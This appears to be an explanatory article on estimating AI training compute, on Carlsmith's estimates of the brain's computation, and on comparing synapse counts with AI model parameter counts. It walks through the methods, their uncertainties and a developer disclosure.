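The interval for SpaceXAI is narrow because most of its chips were in two buildings that outsiders could study. Google and Meta also use their chips for cloud customers or for recommending posts and adverts, and they don't publish how much goes to their leading AI labs. The evidence on Anthropic is inconsistent. The OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, over 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year.

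These totals limit how large a run could be. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. However, a company's total spending is a poor guide to the size of any one run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, hundreds of times what Claude 3.7 Sonnet reportedly cost to train.

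### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI had no exact training compute figure for either GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, but it concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely used less. It reasoned mostly from what OpenAI had the time and the means to do.

Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stages that include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Then researchers found ways to train models to reason, and extra post-training became much more valuable. Epoch AI estimated, from limited data, that the new methods could cut pre-training about tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result with $20 million and $2 million.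 (The dollar amounts are only illustrative. A note to the same article puts GPT-4.5's cost closer to $500 million.)

This shows that OpenAI could have beaten GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run, but it could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself and got an even better model. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and high-quality data, which takes time to collect. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and the public had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI probably chose a smaller model and did as much post-training on it as it could.

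A shortage of chips also makes it unlikely that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount needed to continue the earlier trend. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of that size would take at least 200,000 of them. However, OpenAI had already managed a run as large as GPT-4.5's, so the claim that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 still depends on Epoch AI's guess about the company's priorities. The guess seems reasonable to me, but nothing OpenAI has published confirms it.

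Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to estimate. The model generates answers, which takes two FLOP per active parameter for each token, and then learns from them, which takes another six. The total is therefore eight, or more if the developer discards some of the answers. Estimators could ignore this when post-training was 1% of the total, but Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and an estimate based only on pre-training tokens would miss at least half of the total.

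Epoch AI inferred that such growth couldn't last much more than a year, and that OpenAI would then return to larger runs. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. A year later, Axios reported that OpenAI had described Astra as its largest training run, so the prediction was right. Epoch's Josh You had also told Transformer not to expect a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. The estimate for Astra is 6% below that threshold, but the uncertainty is far too large to tell whether the real figure is above or below it.

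### Confidence grades and missing compute

Epoch AI grades a figure Confident (within a factor of 3), Likely (within a factor of 10) or Speculative (within a factor of about 30), depending on how much the estimator had to assume. Our World in Data gives the example of a developer whose technical paper says it used 30,000 H100s for 45 days, which would earn a Confident grade. The utilisation is still unknown, but the usual 30–50% gives 3.5 × 10²⁵ to 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range well within a factor of 3.

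The grade would be Likely if the number of chips came from a detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast or the size of a data centre. A missing number format, as with MedBERT, can also put an estimate in this category. Speculative estimates are best guesses, for instance from the compute of other models with similar abilities. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example, because both its hardware and its training duration come from second-hand reports. The good fit between those reports and the 2.1 × 10²⁵ figure doesn't make the reports more reliable.

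An error in the compute estimate for one model can also carry over to another, even if the developer states the ratio between them precisely. The start-up Inflection said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI applied that ratio to its own estimate for GPT-4 and got 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the older and weaker Inflection-2 had a reported 10²⁵ FLOP, so Epoch AI recorded 10²⁵ for both Inflection models.

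Even an accurate estimate of the final training run leaves out much of the compute used to develop a model. In 2024, most of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on all of this computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It therefore thinks that GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, although its final run was smaller.

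It is harder to decide how to count synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. A small model that learns from a large model's text benefits from the large model's training, but the usual total for the small model doesn't include the compute used for that training. Epoch AI leaves open whether it should. Models can also help supervise another model's training, and OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant supervising role.

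### A disclosure that tested an estimate

Developers rarely publish anything that outsiders can check their estimates against, but Anthropic did so in December 2026. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic stated that most of its frontier models had used at most 10²⁶ FLOP, and many considerably less. An Anthropic researcher clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning.

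Nesov, the LessWrong commentator who had guessed at the size of Claude Opus 4.5, had put the initial training of the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Replying to backslashN, he accepted that this was probably too high for several of the models and revised his assumptions. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, and now thought that 450 billion and 60 were more likely. The counting formula shows how much difference this makes:

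before: 6 × 6.5 × 10¹¹ × (120 × 6.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

after: 6 × 4.5 × 10¹¹ × (60 × 4.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

His original guess was at least three times too high for any Opus 4 model within Anthropic's limit, an error that would have been within the margin of even a Likely grade. He had based it on Anthropic's prices and the probable cost of running the models, assuming that the chips ran at 60–70% utilisation. He now thinks about 40% is more plausible. The disclosure does not confirm his new numbers, since many other combinations of parameters and tokens would also fall below 10²⁶ FLOP.

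Nesov also noted that Anthropic was referring to most of the Claude models it had released in 2026. The largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but Anthropic has given no figure for them.

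## How much computation does the human brain perform?

A computer running at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could probably perform every mental task that a human brain can, if it had the right software. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reached this estimate after consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods. One H100 chip has roughly this theoretical speed. But other estimates range from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, mainly because nobody knows which of the brain's physical processes a computer would have to reproduce.

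### What the figures mean

Neurons never add or multiply two numbers the way a chip does, so the brain has no FLOP to count directly, and every published figure is an answer to some narrower question. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task the brain can, such as reviewing a scientific paper or solving math competition problems. Only the inputs and outputs matter, so the computer need not work like a brain. Whether it would be conscious is a separate question.

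In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same work, Carlsmith (2020) compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge available to study is made of steel. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough without knowing the minimum, because a better design could use fewer. It also makes little sense to ask how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge without saying what the comparison is for. Similarly, no single number of FLOP/s is the computing power of the brain.

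The estimates also make the big assumption that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the model's anatomy at every time step.

Carlsmith did the research for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now known as Coefficient Giving, which wanted to forecast when advanced AI might arrive. Part of the reasoning came from Dario Amodei, who was then a technical adviser to the organisation and now heads Anthropic. Carlsmith's background is in philosophy. He warns that the experts he interviewed were not a representative sample and may have favoured low estimates. Neuroscientists have no consensus on how much computation the brain performs.

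### Counting spikes

The method that Carlsmith trusts most starts from the brain's parts. He calls it the mechanistic method, and its core is a multiplication:

FLOP/s ≈ synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

Carlsmith takes the number of synapses as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The average firing rate is hard to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates used about that rate for the whole brain. But spikes take energy, and Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has only enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. At an average of 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but researchers may be picking up the most active cells and missing large numbers of nearly silent ones.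 Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

For the last factor, his low figure is one FLOP. When a spike arrives at a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can imitate this with one addition. His high figure is 100 FLOP. It covers the way that a spike's effect builds up and fades over some 20 milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP, and leaves a margin for other complications. The two ends of the range are therefore:

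low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes/s × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

high: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike/s × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

This leaves out the work of deciding when each neuron should fire. There are only about 10¹¹ neurons, thousands of times fewer than synapses, so this might seem too small to matter. However, the formula counts no FLOP for a synapse that is waiting for a spike, whereas a simulation normally updates each neuron many times a second whether it fires or not. The cost depends on how detailed the model of the neuron is:

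| Model of one neuron | FLOP per update | Time between updates | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in AI | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 millisecond | About 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | About 10¹⁷ |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a classic set of equations for the flow of charged particles through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thinks it is more detailed than necessary, and expects that many computational neuroscientists would agree. He therefore uses 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for firing decisions as well.

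Learning adds more computation, since synapses change in strength with experience. In the simplest models, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the recent activity of the two neurons it joins, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. If the brain instead learns roughly as AI models do, learning would about double the computation needed to run it. Slower changes add little because they are rare. In adult mice, for example, only 3–5% of the tiny spines that carry many synapses appear or disappear over two weeks, so a computer could use a great deal of arithmetic on each such event without affecting the total. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning also fits within 100 FLOP per spike.

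Carlsmith's estimates for synapses, firing decisions and learning all give the same range, but this agreement is less reassuring than it may look because the three results are not independent. He says that he started from one FLOP per spike, added a margin, and then noted that various other models fell within it. He also rounds heavily, and treats the sum of the three as the same range.

The most important assumption is that idle synapses need no arithmetic. If a computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, even one FLOP per update would require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is at or above the top of the range. But a computer may not need to model individual neurons. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable and the brain uses many of them to represent the same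 thing. A computer, which has no such noise, might need far fewer than 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones, but has not worked out how low the figure could be.

### Scaling up from the eye

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, measure how much computation they need for it, and scale that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. Its best-known user is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote the journal article *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

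Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, starts with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and each one reports on differences in light within a small patch of the image, which reveal edges and movement. The retina seems to process about ten such images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so:

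10⁶ fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images/s = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), the unit Moravec uses. Carlsmith treats an instruction as about equal to a FLOP, and the difference between them is small compared with the other uncertainties.

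The weak step is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. In his retrospective *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he had earlier scaled by number of neurons instead of by size, and got 10¹³ operations per second. The retina's neurons are small and tightly packed, so it has a larger share of the brain's neurons than of the brain's volume. Carlsmith also tried mass, synapses and energy use, and found that the brain is between a thousand and a million times the retina, depending on the measure. This gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second from the same starting figure for the retina.

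The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to very different light levels, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. A program that did all of this would need more than 10⁹ instructions per second, though nobody has established how many more.

Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict exactly when the retina's output cells will fire, and these networks need far more computation. One, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues built in 2019 from recordings of salamander retinas, takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to predict one second of activity. Most of that computation can be shared between cells, so the amount per cell depends on how many cells the network covers. It is about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell for the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment,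 and would be about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell if the same network could cover 2,500. Carlsmith uses the lower figure, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for a retina with a million output cells. The higher figure would give an estimate 200 times as large.

Scaling up this network and a similar one for primate retinas gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith takes this as only weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low, partly because nobody had shown that the networks needed to be so large and because he was unsure how they would scale to a whole retina.

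He also tried the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an AI model that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, takes about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the model needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To get from there to the brain, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual cortex does a comparable job, and how much larger the model would have to be to do that job as well as a person. In his middle case, the job takes up 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01–0.1% of the brain, and the model needs 100 times as much computation:

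10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.001 to 0.0001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

More cautious and more generous guesses extend this to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷. The result is close to the mechanistic range, but Carlsmith describes both guesses as very made-up, so the match is weak evidence. The visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and it may have no identifiable part that does what an image classifier does.

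### The energy limit

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits what any computer can do with that. The relevant rule is Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1). Before the erasure, the memory could be in either of two states. Afterwards it can be in only one, so the computer has fewer possible arrangements than before. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total disorder of the computer and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered to make up for it. The computer brings this about by giving off heat, at least k × T × ln 2 for each bit. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature:

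1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

20 joules per second ÷ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second

An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. An ideal computer with the brain's power supply could therefore perform at most about 10²¹ of these FLOP per second. Multiplication circuits in real chips also erase intermediate results, roughly 500 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which would reduce the maximum to about 10¹⁹.

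This would settle the upper limit if the brain computed using ordinary FLOP, but the brain may work differently. Landauer's principle restricts only the erasure of information, and a computer can in theory carry out any calculation with almost no erasure by keeping enough information to reverse each step. If neurons did something similar, they might perform the equivalent of many FLOP for every bit they erased.

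Carlsmith thinks this very unlikely, because the brain shows no sign of such efficiency. A single spike in the cortex gives off 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT. Breaking down even one molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells run on, releases about 25 kT, and the brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain would need at least ten ATP molecules to do anything as useful as a FLOP. If so, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain.

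The best evidence for an upper limit is how much energy neurons waste, with Landauer's principle adding only a little support. Carlsmith concludes that the brain's abilities are very unlikely to require more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but he does not consider this a hard physical bound. The argument did not convince some of the experts he consulted.

### Comparing communication

Carlsmith's fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information. The brain is unlikely to have evolved far more computing capacity than its connections could supply with data, so the speed of those connections is some evidence of how much computation it can perform.

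Christiano estimated that neurons send about 10¹¹ bytes a second to nearby cells and 10⁹ bytes a second across the brain. A V100, the 2017-era Nvidia chip from the ImageGPT example, moves 10¹² bytes a second to and from its own memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. Both rates are higher than the brain's, and the chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This suggests that the brain's computation is equivalent to no more than about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

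Comparing memory gives the opposite impression. If each synapse stores about one byte, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The estimate therefore depends on which feature of the chip is compared with the brain.

AI Impacts, a research group, used a standard test of how quickly a computer can trace connections through a large random network. It counted each spike at a synapse as one step along a connection, which gives the brain 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps a second. Eight leading supercomputers all had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second. At the same ratio, the brain would perform between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The mechanistic method is also based on the number of spikes at synapses, so an error in the firing rate would affect both methods. Carlsmith did not check either communication estimate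 in detail and gives them little weight.

### Carlsmith's conclusion

| Method | Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Synapses, firing rates and simple neuron models | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Moravec's figure for the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Networks that predict firing in the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | An image classifier and the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
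| Limit | Energy use and Landauer's principle | At most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Comparison with a V100 chip | At most 10¹⁴ |
| Communication | Steps through a network | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. These probabilities are his personal judgments rather than the results of a formula. He separately gives a median estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for running one particular kind of brain-like model.

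The first statement is weaker than it may sound. "More likely than not" could mean a 55% chance, which would leave a 45% chance that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s falls short, possibly by several orders of magnitude. The true minimum could also be far lower. It is also easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary.

The estimate covers only the hardware needed to run a system with human abilities. Carlsmith stresses that such hardware already existed in 2020. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But nobody had the software, and training it takes far more computation than running it once.

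### Why a detailed copy would need far more

In 2008 the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. Their estimates depend on the level of detail, and as Carlsmith reports them, they span 28 orders of magnitude:

| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s |
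|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemistry inside cells (the "metabolome") | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spikes and cell chemistry, which would take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The attendees were not a random sample, and the figures are rough. Carlsmith points out that the method used for the other figures would give 10¹⁹ for spikes, not 10¹⁸ (10¹⁵ components × 10 FLOP each × 1,000 steps per second).

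Even at the level of spikes, emulating the brain seems to require much more computation than Carlsmith's range. Much of the difference arises because his formula omits idle synapses. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond performs 1,000 to 10,000 times as many updates as his formula counts for the same brain activity.

The other reason is that someone copying a brain doesn't know which details matter, so the safe choice is to include them all. Each step down in scale adds many more parts, which change faster and so must be updated more often. The FLOP/s figures at the bottom of the table have little to do with thinking. Simulating every molecule in a cup of tea would also take a huge number of FLOP/s, though the tea isn't a powerful computer. The energy limit also rules out anything like 10⁴³ ordinary operations a second in a real brain.

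Teams that simulate brains on supercomputers have produced a similar spread of estimates. A group that included IBM's Dharmendra Modha estimated in 2009 that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The group's simulations updated neurons at regular intervals but synapses only when a spike arrived, much as in Carlsmith's formula. According to a 2012 article, the neuroscientist Henry Markram also estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, for a very detailed simulation. In a 2018 talk he estimated 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s for one that tracks molecules, which is more than 11 orders of magnitude higher. Carlsmith cites all of these figures.

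Simulating a brain's behavior requires knowledge of its cells as well as a fast enough computer. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating every neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley model would take about 3.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, so one V100 could in principle simulate more than 200,000 worms at once. Yet as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, because too little was known about the cells. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to build such a simulation, told Carlsmith that no existing model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

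### Could a single neuron be doing much more?

The strongest evidence for a very high figure comes from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one type of large neuron from the cortex and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the simulated neuron's behaviour from the same inputs. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each to predict it accurately to the millisecond. This network explained 94.6% of the variation in the simulated neuron's voltage.

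Much of the difficulty came from one component, the NMDA receptor. This membrane channel, found at many synapses, stays active for a relatively long time and responds differently depending on the cell's voltage. When the researchers removed its effects from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications, each with an addition, for every millisecond of the neuron's activity. This comes to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one cell:

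2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 10¹¹ neurons = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

That is 20,000 times the top of his mechanistic range, and it doesn't include learning. If every neuron required this much computation, an H100 would be about two million times too slow to match a brain.

There are good reasons to doubt that it does. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound and think a smaller one would probably work. Their network also had to reproduce the exact voltage and the timing of every spike, when the brain may rely only on how often a neuron fires. And it was imitating another computer model, which may not be as hard or as easy to imitate as a living cell. The total is also about twice what an ideal computer could achieve with 8-bit FLOP on the brain's energy supply. Real neurons are far from ideal, so they presumably get their results in some way that takes less energy.

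Carlsmith adds that predicting a system can require abilities that the system itself lacks. Forecasters need supercomputers to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a living neuron's abilities directly by teaching it a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that simple models leave out most of what a neuron can do. Christiano was very sceptical that the test would succeed.

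#### Dendrites

The study is part of a wider argument about dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways and produce spikes of their own, but simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body.

Amodei suggested a reason why this might not add much computation. A model without dendrites adds up a neuron's inputs, then applies one non-linear step to determine whether the neuron fires. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, the addition takes 1,000 FLOP and the non-linear step takes 10 FLOP on a generous estimate, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own non-linear step, and the cell body combines the ten results in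 the same way. That takes 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can never be more branches than inputs, so the total can't rise more than about 11-fold.

Carlsmith acknowledges a gap in the argument. It assumes that the computer does some arithmetic for every input at every step, but his own range counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. At one spike a second, 1,000 synapses together receive about one spike per millisecond, so they require about 1 FLOP per millisecond. If the computer also had to recalculate 100 branches every millisecond, it could easily need hundreds of times more. Many models of dendrites use fewer branches, and a program might not have to update them so often. Even so, he thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much compute firing decisions require.

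#### Glia

About half of the brain's cells are not neurons. Most of these are glia, which biologists long regarded as support cells, but some also process information. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes track whether the fish's efforts to swim are moving it, and change its behaviour when they are not.

The brain has about one glial cell per neuron, according to counts that improved on an earlier estimate of ten. If each glial cell needed as much computation as a neuron, the total would at most roughly double. Glia also use very little energy. One study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much as a neuron, which would be surprising if glia did most of the brain's computing. However, a single human astrocyte, a type of glial cell, may contact about two million synapses, far more than a typical neuron has. Carlsmith guesses that glia, like chemical signals that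 spread slowly between cells, matter for what the brain does but don't change the order of magnitude of its estimated computation.

#### Imitating a chip

The most general reply to the very high figures is that imitating a mechanism usually takes much more computation than doing the same job directly. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a chip whose computing speed is known. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors (tiny switches), and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The real figure is about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

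Programmers got a similar result when they simulated the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor. The original chip ran at about a million cycles a second. The simulation ran at about a thousand, on a computer running at about a billion, so each simulated cycle took about a million of the computer's cycles. If synapses are more like transistors than like whole arithmetic operations, even Carlsmith's main range could be far too high.

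The analogy can't show this, because nobody knows which parts of the brain correspond to a chip's transistors and which to its arithmetic. A model that leaves out too much might not perform the brain's tasks, however little computation it required. There is also no reliable way to find the right level of detail. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, in which they could observe and alter anything. The methods found interesting patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

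## Does any AI model have as many parameters as the brain has synapses?

No working AI model is publicly known to have as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest model whose parameters anyone can count, has 2.8 trillion. The brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, or 36 to 360 times as many. GPT-6 Astra is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters, but even then the brain would have 10 to 100 times as many synapses. In 2022 a Chinese team reported a system able to train a model with 174 trillion parameters, but nobody has released a useful model of that size.

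### Counting neurons

Many synapse estimates start from the number of neurons, which most papers put at 86 billion. That number comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues, who used the isotropic fractionator. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes the same method. Researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent, leaving the cell nuclei suspended in liquid. They shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, then stain a few small samples and count the nuclei under a microscope. Because each cell has one nucleus, scaling the count up to the full volume gives the number of cells. A second stain marks NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, to show what fraction of the cells are neurons.

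Azevedo and colleagues had the brains of only four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked back from their published statistics to the individual counts, which were about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. Four brains can't fix an average very precisely. The usual 95% margin of error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of brains, times a factor that allows for the small sample:

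3.182 × 8.1 billion ÷ √4 ≈ 13 billion

The average for men could therefore be from 73 to 99 billion neurons. A second group used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion, so the two ranges don't overlap. The men's brains were heavier, and adjusting for weight would raise the women's average to about 79 billion. But among the women, the lightest brain (1,014 grams) had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 grams) had 63 billion, so the adjustment is doubtful. Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap and says the laboratories may have made errors they didn't notice.

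The older figure of 100 billion, which still circulates, does not seem to come from any study. This uncertainty hardly matters for a comparison with AI, because the lowest and highest of these averages differ by a factor of 1.6, while estimates of the number of synapses differ by a factor of ten.

### From neurons to synapses

Counting synapses usually takes an electron microscope and very thin slices of tissue, so researchers count them in tiny samples and scale up. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (Tang et al., 2001) used samples from the brains of five young men to estimate an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cortex. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (Huttenlocher, 1979) reported about 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre in adults. The cortex has a volume of very roughly half a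 million cubic millimetres, so at that density it would have more like 500 trillion synapses.

The largest piece of human brain mapped at this level of detail is about one cubic millimetre, around a millionth of the whole. For *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) cut it into more than 5,000 slices and photographed them, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. Software then traced about 57,000 cells, including about 16,000 neurons, and found about 150 million synapses. The tissue came from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old with drug-resistant epilepsy. *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* cautions that the tissue's blood vessels had collapsed and parts of its astrocytes were swollen, so it may not be typical.

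Even this sample gives two different totals. Scaling it up by volume gives about 75 trillion synapses in the cortex. Scaling by neurons gives twice that:

150 million synapses ÷ 16,000 neurons ≈ 9,400 synapses per neuron

9,400 × 16 billion neurons in the cortex ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses

The estimate of 16 billion neurons in the cortex is uncertain too. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three other studies, whose averages range from 10 to 21 billion.

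The cortex has only about a fifth of the brain's neurons. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and nearly all of those are tiny granule cells with only about four main inputs each. The usual range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which Carlsmith also used, corresponds to 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The top of the range comes from treating every neuron in the brain like a well-connected cell in the cortex, so it is probably too high. A figure of a few hundred trillion would fit the measurements best, but they are too few and too varied to rule out much of the range.

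### The ratios

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and its parameters have been public since early November 2026. 刘 (2026), in *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, called it the world's largest open model and rounded its size up to 3 trillion parameters. The model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion, the same as Kimi K3.

The larger figures in the table below are much less reliable. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* attributes Astra's figure of 10 trillion parameters to leaks in July 2026, before the model came out. The figures for Qwen 3.8 and Mythos 5 come from 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an August 2026 article that names the wrong company as the developer of Mythos.

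| Model | Parameters | Status of the figure | Synapses per parameter, at 10¹⁴ synapses | Synapses per parameter, at 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Open weights, Nov 2026 | 36 | 360 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 3.5 trillion | Press report, Aug 2026 | 29 | 290 |
| Mythos 5 | 8 trillion | Outside estimate, Aug 2026 | 13 | 125 |
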